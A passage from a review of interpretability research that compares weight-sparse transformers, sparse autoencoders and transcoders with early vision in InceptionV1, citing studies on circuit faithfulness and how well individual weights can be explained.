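Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than describing known behaviour. However, the researchers chose the three circuits to interpret by hand because they seemed simple, and circuits for more complex tasks still contained nodes with several meanings.

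Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that researchers still struggle to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model of that size is small for a language model but much larger than early vision, which has about 676,000 weights.

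Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can produce misleading ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. In another task, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names. The original model was usually right whether or not the two people had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits worked only when the genders differed, so they must have used a different rule from the model's.

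Drori set the deleted parts of the model to zero instead of to their average values, and suggests that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori's results therefore do not refute the circuits of Gao and colleagues.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, and then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this should undo most of the damage from removing the weight. On new text, they found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short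 explanation.

It is also unclear how closely sparse models resemble ordinary ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention of a trained GPT-2 sparser, and found that the most important attention heads for two tasks overlapped with those in the original model by only about 40–50%. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse one alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type. This is promising, but they tested only two such changes and called the results preliminary.

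### The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder avoids these drawbacks by leaving the network unchanged. Its dictionary gives each feature a separate coordinate, so it describes a layer with a lot of superposition as if the layer were much wider and had little. Bricken and colleagues preferred autoencoders partly because the method is fairly weak, and a stronger one might extract features that the network itself cannot use.

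However, the dictionary does not reconstruct the activations perfectly, and even a small error does not guarantee that it has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because each MLP block in their readable model outputs a sum of at most eight known directions out of 8,192. They gave an autoencoder a dictionary of the same size and allowed it eight active features. Its squared error was only about 4% of the output's variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions.

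A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, scored 0.709. This suggests that a dictionary is more trustworthy when it has to reproduce a computation. It is also a reason to be cautious about the autoencoder features in InceptionV1.

### Where early vision still has an advantage

| System | True features known? | Natural task? | Altered to be readable? | Depth of computation |
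|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early vision | No | Yes | No | Five layers, mostly simple features |
| Toy models | Yes | No | Sometimes | Usually one hidden layer |
| MNIST classifiers | No | Yes, but narrow | No | One to three layers |
| SoLU language models | No | Yes | Yes | Up to 64 layers |
| Wide transformer with eight active neurons | Its units are known, but not their meanings | Simple stories | Yes | Five layers |
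| Mixture-of-experts language models | No | Yes | No | Full-size language models |
| Weight-sparse transformers | No | Yes, Python code | Yes | Several layers, understood only for simple tasks |
| Autoencoder dictionary | No | Same as the network it describes | No, but the description is approximate | Same as the network it describes |

Early vision remains the closest case of an ordinary network with little superposition. People can read most of its neurons and many of the weights that connect them, although autoencoders suggest that some features are hidden. Mixture-of-experts models are also readable and come from ordinary training, since developers train them for efficiency, but they still pass information through a crowded residual stream. An autoencoder can describe any network, but its description may be wrong.

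Other systems are now better than early vision for studying some questions. Early vision has no attention, so researchers can't use it to study how a network finds information earlier in a text, but they can use the quotation-mark circuit. Someone testing a new kind of autoencoder would learn more from the wide transformer, because known units matter more for that test than natural training.

Sparse training could also help explain early vision. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from two vision transformers after ordinary training and found that their circuits did not become simpler. It suggests that a network must organise its computation around sparsity during training, but does not test this. One could train InceptionV1 with sparse weights from the start. If it learned the same curve and boundary detectors, the thousands of small weights in the original model that researchers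 have not explained would probably be unnecessary. If its early neurons changed as much as its later ones, that would cast doubt on the idea that early vision has little superposition in the original model.
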